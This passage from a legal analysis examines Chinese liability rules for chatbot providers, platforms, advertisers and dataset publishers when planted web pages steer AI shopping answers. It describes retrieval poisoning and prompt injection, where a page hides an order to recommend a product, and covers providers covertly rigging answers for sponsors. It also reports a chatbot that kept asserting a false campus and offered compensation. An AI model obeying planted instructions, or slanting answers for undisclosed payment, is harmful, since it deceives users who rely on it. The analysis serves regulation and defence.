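For damage to reputation, Cheng Xiao thinks a provider is liable for its "own act" only if it was at fault, though he treats a breach of a legal duty as fault. Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, goes further in the provider's favour. He argues that AI platforms remain network service providers under existing law, and he criticises the regulatory documents for failing to separate supplying content from supplying a service.

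Courts have split similarly over copyright. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases about images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. One court found infringement simply because the service had generated the images. The other considered whether the provider was at fault and held that providers have no general duty to screen all content in advance. Neither court interpreted the duties a provider owes to a regulator, and the second ruling is somewhat hard to reconcile with the review duty in the deep synthesis provisions.

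Chen and Zhu, who work on competition law at Nankai University, argue that a provider does not bear full responsibility merely for citing false material, but that it also cannot claim an automatic exemption by calling its technology neutral. They divide the provider's work by how much it controls. Managing training data and dealing with illegal content are legal duties. Screening retrieved sources, showing users where information came from and verifying sources in high-risk fields are practices that providers can develop further, depending on the service and the risk. Responsibility in a given case depends on the specific rule, the provider's actual control, its fault and the harm.

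The article is a newspaper commentary and is not binding, but its middle position fits the text of the Interim Measures best. The strict reading would leave Articles 4(5) and 14 without most of their meaning if it applied to ordinary errors. It is more plausible for content that is both false and harmful, because the ban in Article 4(1) is unconditional. An inspector should therefore first decide whether the answer contains prohibited content. If it does, the provider is at serious risk even with good safeguards, while a case about a merely wrong answer depends on the safeguards.

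### Pages that the service retrieves

The wristband answers almost certainly came from web search, which the written duties cover least. Article 7 applies to pre-training, optimization training and other handling of training data. A page that the service finds, shows to the model and then discards is not used for training. The national standard likewise defines training data as data that "serve directly as input for model training". It requires a provider to check the material behind a list of web addresses, but only if the provider uses that material for training.

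A provider that collects the insider's blog to train a future model has to sample the source, filter the text and keep records. Oddly, neither Article 7 nor the standard's data rules apply if its chatbot retrieves the same blog while answering a customer and repeats what it says. Retrieval gets the content to customers faster than training does, and is much more useful to a GEO firm.

One clause of the standard might cover part of the gap. It requires providers to monitor "model input content" continuously to prevent malicious input attacks, and a retrieved page is technically input. The examples are injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks. An injection attack hides instructions in the text that a model reads, so a page with a concealed order to recommend the Apollo-9 would fit well. The insider's articles contained ordinary but false sentences, and calling them an attack of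 this kind would require a generous reading.

The assessment has the same gap, because the standard does not require the assessor to turn on web search during the output tests. A service can therefore pass based on its model's outputs alone, then answer the public using whatever pages its search tool returns.

The provider's general duties still apply. As Cheng Xiao summarizes them, Articles 7 and 8 of the algorithm recommendation provisions require a provider to have systems for reviewing its algorithms and published information, and to evaluate its models, data and results regularly. "Data" here covers more than training data. The review duty in the deep synthesis provisions covers the finished answer, wherever its claims came from. Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures requires measures suited to the type of service. A search chatbot's answers depend on web pages, so a provider that made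 no effort to judge those pages would struggle to show that its measures suited the service.

Source screening is therefore not quite optional, though 陈 and 朱's distinction might be read that way. No article requires a provider to verify each page before using it, and a regulator could not fault a provider merely because its chatbot read a blog. But the provider must take steps to improve accuracy, and for this kind of service those steps will nearly always involve its sources. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the provider gives less weight to anonymous promotional posts, noticed that every claim about the wristband came from a few new articles, and blocked those articles after a complaint.

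### A provider that manipulates its own answers

So far the provider has been careless at worst, but it could also be the manipulator. For example, the chatbot's operator might own a wristband brand and set its search tool to place that brand first, or take money from another manufacturer to place that manufacturer's brand first.

The ban on manipulating search rankings in Article 14 of the algorithm recommendation provisions does not cover a GEO firm, but it binds the model provider directly. The search behind an AI answer produces a ranking, so rigging it fits the wording well. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the provider leaves the search results alone and instructs the model to praise a sponsor, because the answer is slanted but the ranking of the pages is genuine. A regulator could argue that a list of recommended products is itself a ranking, though the wording does not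 settle the point.

Article 4(3) of the Interim Measures fits both versions better. It bars using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to engage in monopoly or unfair competition. Han Kun discusses the clause in connection with data scraping and treats it as a duty on providers to compete fairly. Favouring one's own product in answers that users take to be neutral is at least as natural an example of what the clause bars. The national standard also lists unfair competition through algorithms among the risks a provider must test for.

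Every search tool has to rank some pages above others, so ranking alone is not manipulation. DeepSeek's preference for government sites and central media is a judgment about reliability, even if it helps some companies and hurts others. To show manipulation, an inspector would want evidence of another purpose, such as a payment, an instruction naming a brand, or a change in ranking that the sources themselves don't explain. Article 19 helps the inspector because it requires the provider to explain how its algorithms work.

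Selling placement can be lawful. A clearly marked advertisement beside an answer does not distort the answer, but an undisclosed paid recommendation inside it does, and may also break advertising law. A provider that sells such recommendations cannot use the arguments available to a company deceived by outsiders, because it knew what it was doing. The debate over Article 9 does not change this result.

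### Penalties

Once an inspector has established a breach of the Interim Measures, Article 21 determines the penalty. Regulators apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other laws and administrative regulations if any of these penalize the conduct. Otherwise, they can warn the provider, criticize it in an official notice or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Conduct that breaches public security rules or amounts to a crime leads to separate penalties.

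The final text dropped the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that no other law covered, along with regulators' power to end a service rather than only suspend it. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* points out that fines under other legislation remain possible. But a provider whose only failing was a weak effort on accuracy may face a warning and an order to improve, with no fine. Regulators can still suspend a service, which for a popular chatbot would cost far more than the dropped fine.

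Article 21 applies only to breaches of the Interim Measures, so a regulator who finds that a provider rigged its search rankings must penalize the provider under the algorithm recommendation provisions or competition law.

The Cybersecurity Law changed in January 2026 and now mentions AI expressly. The first paragraph of Article 20, as Cheng Xiao quotes it, commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is addressed to the state, and it doesn't require accurate answers or set a penalty for false ones. To fine a provider under this law, a regulator has to find a duty elsewhere in it that the provider broke and apply the penalty for that duty. The regulator also has to use the version in force when the answer was given, so an answer from December 2025 falls under the old text.

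## Judging a damages claim against the provider

None of these penalties compensates someone who bought a useless product on a chatbot's advice. To get money from the provider, the buyer has to sue under the Civil Code, where a breach of regulatory duties can be evidence that the provider was careless. In the closest Chinese decision so far, a chatbot gave a false answer about a university campus. Nobody had planted the false information, but a wristband buyer would face the same questions about fault, harm and causation.

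### The invented campus

The Hangzhou Internet Court announced its decision on WeChat on 29 December 2025, and most press coverage followed in January. The judgment was still unpublished in February, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a commentary by King & Wood Mallesons lawyers that draws on the court's post. The fullest account of the facts is in People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

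A user surnamed Liang registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025 and accepted its user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. He objected, but the chatbot kept replying that the campus existed. It also proposed that he receive 100,000 yuan if its content turned out to be wrong. When Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He then sued there.

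Reports differ on what the error was. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes a campus that did not exist. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a wrong location for the main campus and adds that Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling. The People's Court Daily account fits the Sixth Tone version better. The difference does not affect the court's reasoning.

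Liang claimed 9,999 yuan, arguing that the answer had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The company replied that it had taken proper care, that a model's output is not a promise, and that Liang had lost nothing. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

### Why the promise did not bind the company

Under Chinese law, a promise takes effect only if it is someone's declaration of intent. The court held that an AI model cannot make such a declaration, or deliver one as the company's agent, representative or messenger, because it is not a legal person. The company also had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own promise. Social attitudes and business practice did not yet give Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer, and there was no evidence that the company had agreed to be bound by whatever its chatbot generated.

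A chatbot's offer can still bind its operator. If a shop programs its assistant to offer refunds within seven days, the shop is making that offer through the model.

### Fault or product liability

Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the Civil Code recognizes three kinds of liability. The default is ordinary fault liability under Article 1165(1), where the claimant generally has to prove fault. In some situations, a statute presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. In others, a statute imposes liability without fault. Product liability is of this last kind, so a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by its defective product even if it was careful.

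The court decided that the chatbot was a service, which is how the Interim Measures describe generative AI, and not a product. Liang therefore had to show carelessness. The court gave four reasons for requiring fault. A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard for inspectors to apply. The information it generates is not normally highly dangerous. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer. Liability without fault might also overburden providers and hold back the industry.

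The later national standard for generative AI sets no error limit for ordinary advice, so it does not undermine the point about quality standards. The point about control is weaker when an answer comes from retrieved pages, because the provider decides how its search tool ranks sources and which pages to block, even though it cannot predict every sentence.

The Supreme People's Court has since made fault the general rule. Article 3 of its 24-article Opinions on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, applies ordinary fault liability unless a statute provides otherwise. In *规则转译* (2026), published in Legal Daily, law professor Sun Haoliang lists factors for judging fault that include the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the extent of the potential harm, and whether prevention was technically possible. Sun adds that physical AI products such as self-driving cars remain under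 product liability. The maker of a real wristband with faulty built-in AI might therefore face a no-fault claim, while the provider of a chatbot that merely recommended it would not.

The Opinions are a policy document, not a statute or formal judicial interpretation. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026) explains that interpretations are meant to last and take longer to draft. The Opinions create no new law, but Zhao notes that they carry considerable authority in practice. The Hangzhou decision carries less, because Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier rulings.

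### The care the company owed

Liang said that the answer had made him miss a chance to apply and had cost him effort in checking facts and pursuing his rights. This was purely economic loss, with no injury to his person, property or reputation. The court held that a loss of this kind does not show by itself that the company acted unlawfully. Liang had to show that the company had breached a duty of care, and the court described three such duties:

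- The provider must strictly review output for toxic, harmful and illegal information.
- It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong. Where a question touches on personal or property safety, it must give a direct warning at the right moment.
- It must use the technical measures common in the industry, so that its service is about as reliable as the market average. Services for medicine, counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard.

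Cheng Xiao, a Tsinghua professor, wrote in People's Court Daily that a provider's duty to prevent prohibited content is a duty of result, so the provider is at fault once its service generates illegal information. For accuracy, the provider only has to make a reasonable effort. A claimant is therefore better off showing that an answer was illegal than that it was inaccurate.

Liang's case concerned accuracy, and the company had made the necessary effort. It displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed its security filings and assessments, and it gave the court evidence of several layers of safeguards, including retrieval.

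The court was right to count retrieval in the company's favour, since a model that consults the university's website is less likely to invent a campus. But retrieval also brought the wristband articles to their readers. In a case about planted pages, a court would have to examine how the provider chose and checked its sources, and merely having a search tool should not be enough.

Liang also failed on harm and causation. He had no evidence of a missed application or extra costs, and the court found that the false answer had not materially influenced his decisions about applying. Either finding would have defeated the claim even if the company had been careless. The court's three duties have therefore not yet been tested in a case involving a real loss. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers regard it as an open question what more a provider would owe if a false answer seriously harmed a child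 or an elderly user.

### Notice, and false answers about people

Article 1195 of the Civil Code applies when users infringe other people's rights through a network service, such as by posting defamatory content on a site. The person harmed can send the service a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The service must forward the notice to the user and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post or disconnecting a link. If it fails to act in time, it shares liability with the user for the additional harm. A person who sends a mistaken notice is liable for the damage it causes. Under Article 1197, a service also shares liability if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing.

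A chatbot does not fit these articles neatly because it writes the text itself. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), on the Supreme People's Court's website, confirms that courts can still apply Article 1195 by analogy. A person whose reputation, privacy or other personality rights are violated by a model's output can notify the provider. If the provider does not promptly take measures such as stopping the output, it becomes liable for the resulting damage. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026) that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check such a huge volume of answers in advance, but can and should act once notified.

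The Opinions apply this rule to harm caused by the model's own hallucinations and by users who deliberately provoke infringing content with prompts or similar means. Neither describes a GEO firm, which puts pages on the web and waits for other people to ask innocent questions. A court could read "similar means" broadly enough to cover planting pages, but the phrase seems to describe someone who is using the chatbot. The omission matters less for someone defamed by a planted page, because the model still generated the infringing content automatically and the duty to act on notice should still apply.

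A court has already held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge against someone. An article on the drafting of the Opinions, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), contrasts that case with the Hangzhou decision. The two results are compatible because reputation has stronger protection than purely economic interests. A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal has suffered an injury the law recognizes, even without losing any money.

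Such a claimant may also find it easier to prove fault. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, argues that courts should presume fault where the defendant acts as a handler of personal information, and require ordinary proof elsewhere. The damages might still be small. Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, thinks providers in personality-rights cases are usually only negligent and should pay modest sums. He suggests they send a correction to the users who saw the false statement. A similar correction would work well for a manipulated shopping answer, if the provider still knows who received it.

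### The Ultraman cases

The two Ultraman copyright cases show how much depends on a court's view of the provider's control. In the case the Guangzhou Internet Court decided on 8 February 2024, users who typed "Ultraman" into a website offering AI dialogue and image generation received pictures that closely resembled the character. The court found infringement based on the pictures alone and, as Ran and colleagues note, considered fault only when setting damages.

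The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on a different kind of service on 25 September 2024 (the date given in a Hogan Lovells case note). Users of this platform had uploaded Ultraman pictures and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that steer an image generator towards a particular subject. Because the users had supplied the pictures and decided what to generate, the court did not treat the platform as a direct infringer. It asked whether the platform was at fault for helping them, and considered the type of service, how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how far it might spread, how the platform made money, and what precautions it had taken. The platform lost because its precautions were inadequate, but the court refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material because some uses might be lawful.

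The different facts explain part of the disagreement, since the Guangzhou company's users had typed a name and uploaded nothing. But the courts also asked different questions, and the Supreme People's Court's later approach is closer to Hangzhou's. Under the Opinions, judges in copyright cases should weigh the type of service, each party's role, the source of the training data, the precautions and the profits. A company cannot escape liability just because an AI generated the infringing content.

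The provider of a chatbot that recommends the Apollo-9 has more control over the answer than the Hangzhou platform had over its users' pictures, because the buyer only asks for a wristband and the provider's own system finds the articles and relies on them. But a fake brand is harder to filter out than a famous character like Ultraman, since an unknown brand may simply be new. The provider has less of an excuse for missing the manipulation when the articles advertise "black hole-level battery life".

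### Three versions of a buyer's claim

Suppose a retired woman asks a chatbot to recommend a smart health wristband. It recommends the Apollo-9, and she pays 600 yuan to a shop that sends her a cheap band with none of the advertised functions. She may have better claims against the shop and the marketers, but she sues the provider. The Hangzhou case involved no outside manipulation, so the analysis that follows is not settled law.

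Regardless of what the provider knew, she can prove harm more easily than Liang could, because she has a receipt. She also has to show that the answer led her to buy. A dated copy of the conversation and a purchase an hour later would be good evidence. Her case would be weaker if she had already picked the Apollo-9 from an advertisement and only asked the chatbot to confirm her choice.

If the provider knew nothing about the false articles, she will probably lose. The provider will point to its warnings, its filings and its use of the industry's usual safeguards. Her best reply is that those safeguards included no serious check on sources. This argument will become stronger if filters against GEO manipulation, like the one DeepSeek advertises, work and become common, because a provider without one will then fall below the market average. She could also argue that fake health claims are illegal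 content, which Cheng Xiao thinks providers must succeed in keeping out of their outputs. That might work if another law clearly prohibits the claims, but a court could answer that the advertising is what is illegal and that the chatbot was not advertising anything.

Suppose that another customer had sent the provider links to the false articles a month earlier, and the provider had done nothing. Her claim becomes much stronger, because under Article 1165(1) she can argue that a company is at fault if it knows about a specific falsehood, can easily block it and leaves it in place. Zhou's reason for excusing providers, that they cannot check everything in advance, no longer applies. She does not need the notice rule in the Opinions or Article 1197. She cannot rely directly on the notice rule, because it protects personality rights and she has lost money, and Article 1197 is a poor fit if the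 GEO firm posted its articles on somebody else's platform.

The details of the notice would matter, because the provider can learn what to block from a list of links with proof that the manufacturer does not exist, but very little from a complaint such as "Your wristband advice is rubbish". The provider also needs some time to check, because a rival could report a genuine product as fake. If she bought the band an hour after the notice arrived, the provider could reasonably say that it had no chance to act.

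Xiong Qi suggests that necessary measures in copyright cases could include changing a model's parameters if a particular prompt keeps producing the same infringing content. Dealing with planted pages will rarely require such a change. The Opinions also mention blocking prompts, but stopping a chatbot from discussing wristbands at all would be excessive.

Her claim is strongest in the third version, where a manufacturer paid the provider to recommend the Apollo-9 and the answer did not disclose the payment. The provider chose the recommendation, so it cannot argue that the output was unforeseeable, and a general warning that AI makes mistakes does not disclose that a brand paid to be recommended. The provider's fault is intentional if it knew that the band did not exist, and it was at least careless if it took the money without checking.

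Payment could also affect whether a promise in an answer is binding. Suppose the provider instructs the model to say in a sponsored answer that buyers can get their money back. The provider would then have used the model to communicate a promise, which the Hangzhou court found Liang's chatbot company had not done. The promise could bind the provider, the manufacturer or both, depending on its wording.

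Courts have already been stricter with companies whose AI tools serve to produce falsehoods. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026) summarizes a case in which a Hangzhou court ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan and stop offering AI writing tools that generated fake recommendations for a social media platform. The court treated this as unfair competition that harmed the platform, so the decision does not establish a buyer's right to damages. It does show that calling a tool a neutral service is a poor defence when the tool's purpose is to fabricate content.

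### Proving what happened inside the model

The main objection to a fault test is that users cannot prove fault. The woman who bought the wristband can save the answer and perhaps its listed sources, but she cannot see how the service ranked the pages, what its filters did or whether anyone read earlier complaints. Zhu finds causation especially hard to prove in these cases. *AIGC大模型中内源性幻觉难题溯源与版权规制路径*, an article on hallucination and copyright, proposes making the provider prove that it took proper steps against hallucinations.

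The Supreme People's Court accepts much of this argument for copyright. Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, told reporters that AI is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence, as China Youth Daily reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). A copyright owner therefore only has to provide initial evidence that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data, training process and how the model operates. A consumer who receives a false shopping answer faces the same opacity, but the Opinions contain no equivalent rule for her.

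Supporters of the fault test reply that strict liability would make providers pay for errors they cannot prevent. Xiao Wan, who heads the Hangzhou court's cross-border trade division, warned in People's Court Daily that strict liability could have a chilling effect while the technology is still developing. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that a company without fault should not have to pay. The Supreme People's Court's president expressed similar thinking in March, telling the legislature that courts had respected a "margin for error" in innovation, as Dang (2026) reports in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*.

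The FORGE tests support the claim that some errors cannot be avoided at reasonable cost. Under strict liability, a provider might well choose a filter as indiscriminate as the strictest ones in those tests, and that filter would remove small honest brands from its answers first.

This is a good argument against strict liability, but it does not justify making the user prove everything. A court can keep the fault test and still expect the provider to show its source rules, search logs and complaint records once the buyer has presented the false answer and a receipt. A careful company would have little trouble doing so, and the company in Liang's case submitted evidence of its safeguards anyway. A full presumption of fault would be harder to introduce because the Civil Code allows one only where a statute provides for it.

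Manipulation cases may also be easier to prove than cases about ordinary hallucinations. The buyer does not have to explain why the model produced a sentence if she can show that the chatbot cited an article containing the same sentence. She still needs evidence of what the company knew and whether anyone paid it, but that evidence is in emails, complaint files and contracts, which judges are used to reading.

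## Judging those who host or supply the content

A chatbot could praise the Apollo-9 only because someone had posted articles about it and a website had carried them. The three AI measures impose few duties on account holders, media intermediaries, content platforms and dataset publishers. Most of the rules that bind these parties come from an older regulation on online content and, when payment is involved, from advertising law.

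The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019) took effect on 1 March 2020, well before chatbots became popular. Their main duties apply regardless of who or what wrote a text, so they also cover anyone who publishes fake reviews written by hired writers, which the AI measures do not cover.

### The account holder

Article 41 defines a producer of online information content as an organization or individual that makes, copies or publishes it. The Chinese text lists the three verbs, and the natural reading is that doing any one of them is enough, although the English translation joins them with "and". On that reading, an account holder who only posts finished articles is a producer.

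Article 6 lists eleven kinds of illegal information that producers may not publish. Most, such as state secrets, terrorism and pornography, have nothing to do with shopping. A fake wristband review fits best under the last item, which covers anything prohibited by other laws or administrative regulations, since advertising and competition law prohibit false commercial claims. A smear against a rival brand could also fall under the item on insult, defamation and other violations of people's rights. The item on rumours that disturb the economic order seems to concern harm on a larger scale than a fake review of one wristband would cause.

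Article 7 requires producers to take measures to prevent "adverse" information. Its list includes exaggerated headlines that do not match the text, and ends with a catch-all for anything else that harms the online "ecology", which could cover almost any fake review.

The Interim Measures use the same term when they make an AI provider responsible "as a producer". Under the 2020 provisions, a producer must keep out illegal content and guard against adverse content, but does not have to guarantee that everything it publishes is true. This supports the narrower reading of the provider's responsibility.

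Two other articles deal with conduct. Article 22 forbids anyone to publish or delete information, or otherwise interfere with how information appears, in order to harm others' rights or make illegal gains. This describes poisoning better than anything in the AI measures. Article 24 forbids fake traffic, false account registration, account trading and the manipulation of user accounts. But neither article sets a fine. Article 38 refers the regulator to other laws and administrative regulations, so the regulator needs a second legal basis before it can punish anyone. If a post is illegal under Article 6, Article 34 requires the platform to act first, by warning the account holder or by restricting or closing the account.

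Article 6 does not mention knowledge or fault, so someone who reposts a fake ranking in good faith has still published it. In most such cases, taking the post down should be enough. Xiao Xiangguang (2026), in Hunan Daily's *可信GEO的破局之道*, describes an investor who lost tens of thousands of yuan on one trade after an AI service repeated wrong figures from a self-published article. Xiao treats this as poisoning but gives no evidence that the writer meant to deceive. A blogger who was only careless should correct the figures. Someone who invents a review knows it is false and cannot claim to have been careless.

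A paid reviewer may have a further duty. Under the Advertising Law, a person who recommends a product in their own name or image is an endorser, and endorsers may not recommend products they have never used. This would rule out endorsing the Apollo-9, which nobody has ever used.

### The media intermediary

An intermediary that runs articles on its own website is a producer like any other. One that only passes them on to other sites could argue that it publishes nothing, but that argument largely fails under advertising law. The law covers commercial activity that introduces goods directly or indirectly, so an article presented as an expert review can be an advertisement if a seller pays for it.

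Article 2 of the law distinguishes the advertiser, who wants the product promoted, from the advertising agent and the advertising publisher. An agent designs, produces or places advertisements for a client, and a publisher runs them for the advertiser or its agent. An agency that sells placement on a hundred websites is therefore normally an agent, and each site that carries the article is a publisher, even if it is paid only a few dozen yuan.

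Article 34 requires both to examine the supporting documents and verify the content, and bars them from going ahead if the documents are incomplete or do not match the claims. An intermediary that did not check therefore cannot plead ignorance. Asking for the manufacturer's business licence and a test report on the health functions would have stopped the Apollo-9 articles, because neither the manufacturer nor the product existed.

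Regulators may be stricter about health claims. In *关于促进互联网平台广告规范健康发展的指导意见* (2025), Shanghai's market regulator calls for strict supervision of advertising that affects people's health or the safety of their property. The guidance is local, but it would probably cover advertising for a band that claims to monitor elderly people's health.

### The platform

The 2020 provisions place many more duties on platforms than on account holders. Article 9 requires platforms to have systems for registering users, managing accounts, reviewing posts and comments, patrolling the site in real time, and dealing with rumours and information from illegal trades. Platforms must also have trained staff suited to their size and business. Article 16 requires them to offer an easy way to complain and to report back on the result.

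Article 10 forbids a platform from spreading illegal information and requires it to guard against adverse information. When it discovers either, it must immediately deal with the content, keep records and report to the authorities. The ban on spreading illegal information is unconditional, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to act that begins on discovery. On a workable reading, the platform must run a serious review system from the start and is plainly at fault if it leaves up a post it knows to be illegal. A separate civil notice rule applies if the post infringes someone's rights.

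A platform has less excuse for content that it promotes. Article 11 bars adverse information from prominent places such as popular recommendations, rankings and the front pages of shopping platforms. Article 12 applies the same limits to personalized recommendation systems. A fake review is therefore more serious for the platform when the platform puts it at the top of a list than when a few people find it by searching.

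In the wristband test, it would be harsh to blame the platform for missing two gadget reviews in two hours, although a human reviewer might have questioned the phrase "quantum entanglement sensing". After the broadcast, the platforms had good reason to check for the articles. Xiao reports that at least one model was still recommending the band 12 hours later. A platform still hosting the articles then could not credibly claim to be unaware of the problem. Removing the originals might not have been enough, because 陈 and 朱 point out that reposts and cached copies can keep a false claim circulating.

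If a platform's review or complaint system is inadequate, the CAC's local offices can summon it for a talk, warn it and order it to improve by a deadline. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the site. If a platform spreads illegal content, Article 35 applies the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other legislation.

A platform becomes an advertising publisher if it takes money to place a review or push it to more readers, but not merely because a user posts an advertisement. A publisher has to check the documents and claims, and can be fined under advertising law if it doesn't. A platform that matches brands with reviewers for a commission looks more like an agent. In other cases the platform remains a host, but Article 45 of the Advertising Law still requires it to stop illegal advertisements that it knows about or should know about. The same company can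 be a publisher for one review and a host for the next, so an investigator needs its invoices as well as the posts.

### The dataset publisher

The dataset publisher is the furthest removed from the AI's answer and has the fewest clear duties. On a literal reading, anyone who puts a collection of web pages online for download is a producer under the 2020 provisions, because they are copying and publishing content. Applying the provisions strictly would make the compiler of a billion pages responsible for every false advertisement among them, which is unrealistic.

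The AI rules place the duty to check mainly on whoever trains the model. Article 14 of the deep synthesis provisions also requires technical supporters to manage their training data properly, but a dataset publisher probably doesn't count as a technical supporter. A campaign led to the removal of some datasets in 2026, but still no general rule requires publishers to verify every page.

The publisher's knowledge should therefore matter most. The publisher has a poor defence if it added planted reviews on purpose, kept distributing them after a specific warning, or sold the data as verified without verifying it. Its control is also limited, because it cannot delete copies that developers have already downloaded, but it can publish a corrected version and tell the people who have the old one.

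### What AI labels would catch

The newest duties for content suppliers concern labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 1 September 2025, along with GB 45438-2025, a mandatory technical standard that sets out how to make the labels.

There are two kinds of labels. A visible label is one that people can notice, such as a line of text at the start or end of an article. AI services must add one if their output could confuse or mislead the public. A hidden label is placed in the metadata, the descriptive information in a file's header. It identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the service's name or code and a content number.

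Platforms have to check the metadata of what users upload, and Article 6 gives them three possible notices to place beside a post:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells readers that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI output.

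Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Article 10 repeats the deep synthesis provisions' ban on removing, altering or hiding labels, but only where the act is malicious. It also bans forging labels and supplying tools or services for any of these acts. A user can lawfully obtain a copy without a visible label if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling it. The service must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

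If the Liqing program runs on generative AI, its seller should have labeled the articles, and the insider should have declared them when he posted them. But if he pasted the text into a blog editor, no file metadata would have come with it. The rules do not require hidden marks in the text itself because, according to the CAC's published answers on the measures, these are still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The platform would have had to recognize the articles from their style or other traces. A generated product photo would be easier to trace because its file can carry metadata.

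The labeling rules would therefore catch a careless operator who left a visible label in the text, or one who provably removed it. They would not apply to reviews by hired writers. A labeled article could still shape a chatbot's answer, because the measures do not require AI services to give labeled pages less weight or to pass the label on to users.

A label shows how an article was produced, but not whether its claims are true or whether anyone paid for them. An accurate product description that a real manufacturer drafted with a chatbot would carry the same label as a glowing review of the Apollo-9.

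### Fifty labeled reviews

Suppose a platform hosts fifty reviews of a real wristband, posted from fifty accounts over two weeks and all labeled as AI-generated. One praises the strap, another the display, and a third describes how well the writer's father now sleeps. No moderator could disprove any of them, and none mentions that the heart-rate reading is unreliable. When a user asks a chatbot to find a wristband for an elderly parent, it retrieves several of these reviews and answers that users widely recommend the wristband.

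陈 and 朱 discuss a similar case, in which a company repeatedly posts selected claims, none of which is obviously false on its own. They think it is unsettled how to judge the overall impression the claims give and how to prove that the posts changed the AI's answer. They also warn that frequent posting is not unlawful in itself.

The platform should first find out whether the reviewers exist. If a program invented the father and his sleep, the review is false, however modest it sounds. Xiaohongshu, a social platform popular for product reviews, takes the same view. In February 2026 it was still focusing on labels and announced that it would limit the reach of unlabeled AI content (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). By November, its head of AI governance, Liu Xing, said that a label does not excuse invented experiences or identities (祝,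 2026, *小红书最新披露：超18万篇AI虚假笔记被处置*).

Liu also explained that the platform now judges accounts and networks as well as single posts. It looks for machine-like posting times, links between accounts, near-identical content and deliberate failure to declare AI use. The fifty reviews would pass the check on declaring AI use but might well fail the others. The 2020 provisions provide a good basis for this approach. If one operator controls all fifty accounts, the platform can rely on the ban on manipulating accounts without having to prove that the strap is uncomfortable.

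Xiaohongshu had already announced penalties for such accounts in March. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu targets AI-managed accounts in push to clean up content* (2026) reports that the platform was targeting fake product endorsements, among other content. Occasional violations would lead to warnings or reduced reach, and accounts run entirely by AI would be permanently banned. Li's *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (2026) describes how some of these accounts also generated comments and private messages to look like real people.

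A platform with a working review system should not be responsible for the fifty reviews on the day they appear. It should become responsible once its own checks or a detailed complaint show that one operator is behind them, because it then knows about the scheme and is the only company that can close the accounts. A platform that never looks for links between accounts has a weaker defense, since Article 9 requires it to manage them. If fifty real customers wrote honest reviews with AI help, the platform has little reason to remove them, unless the manufacturer paid for them and nobody disclosed the payment.

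The example becomes harder if the operator puts five reviews on each of ten platforms. Five reviews wouldn't show much of a pattern, and it would be unfair to expect each platform to find one. The AI service that retrieves the reviews together is better placed to detect that they all appeared in the same fortnight and left out the same defect.

Platforms' own figures suggest that such networks are common. In 2026, up to late November, Xiaohongshu acted against 38,000 posts with AI-fabricated experiences, 36,000 with fake AI personas and 11,000 that used AI to inflate activity. Douyin reported on 28 October 2026 that it had acted against 1.135 million videos and 507,000 accounts in about a month. Its five categories, which include impersonating celebrities and mass-copying popular formats, do not mention manipulating chatbots. Neither company's figures show how much it missed. Liu acknowledged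 that a platform on its own can do no more than close accounts, and that operators then open new ones. Xiaohongshu has therefore also passed leads to the police, who arrested six suspects with its help.

On 2 December, Xiaohongshu said it would act against GEO marketers who use fake posts, comments or interactions to steer its own AI assistant, Diandian, Yicai reported. Because Xiaohongshu both hosts the content and provides the AI, it can examine the accounts behind the content as well as the answers they influence. It would therefore find it much harder than an outside chatbot company to argue that it could not have seen the connection.

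## Judging the marketing firm and its client

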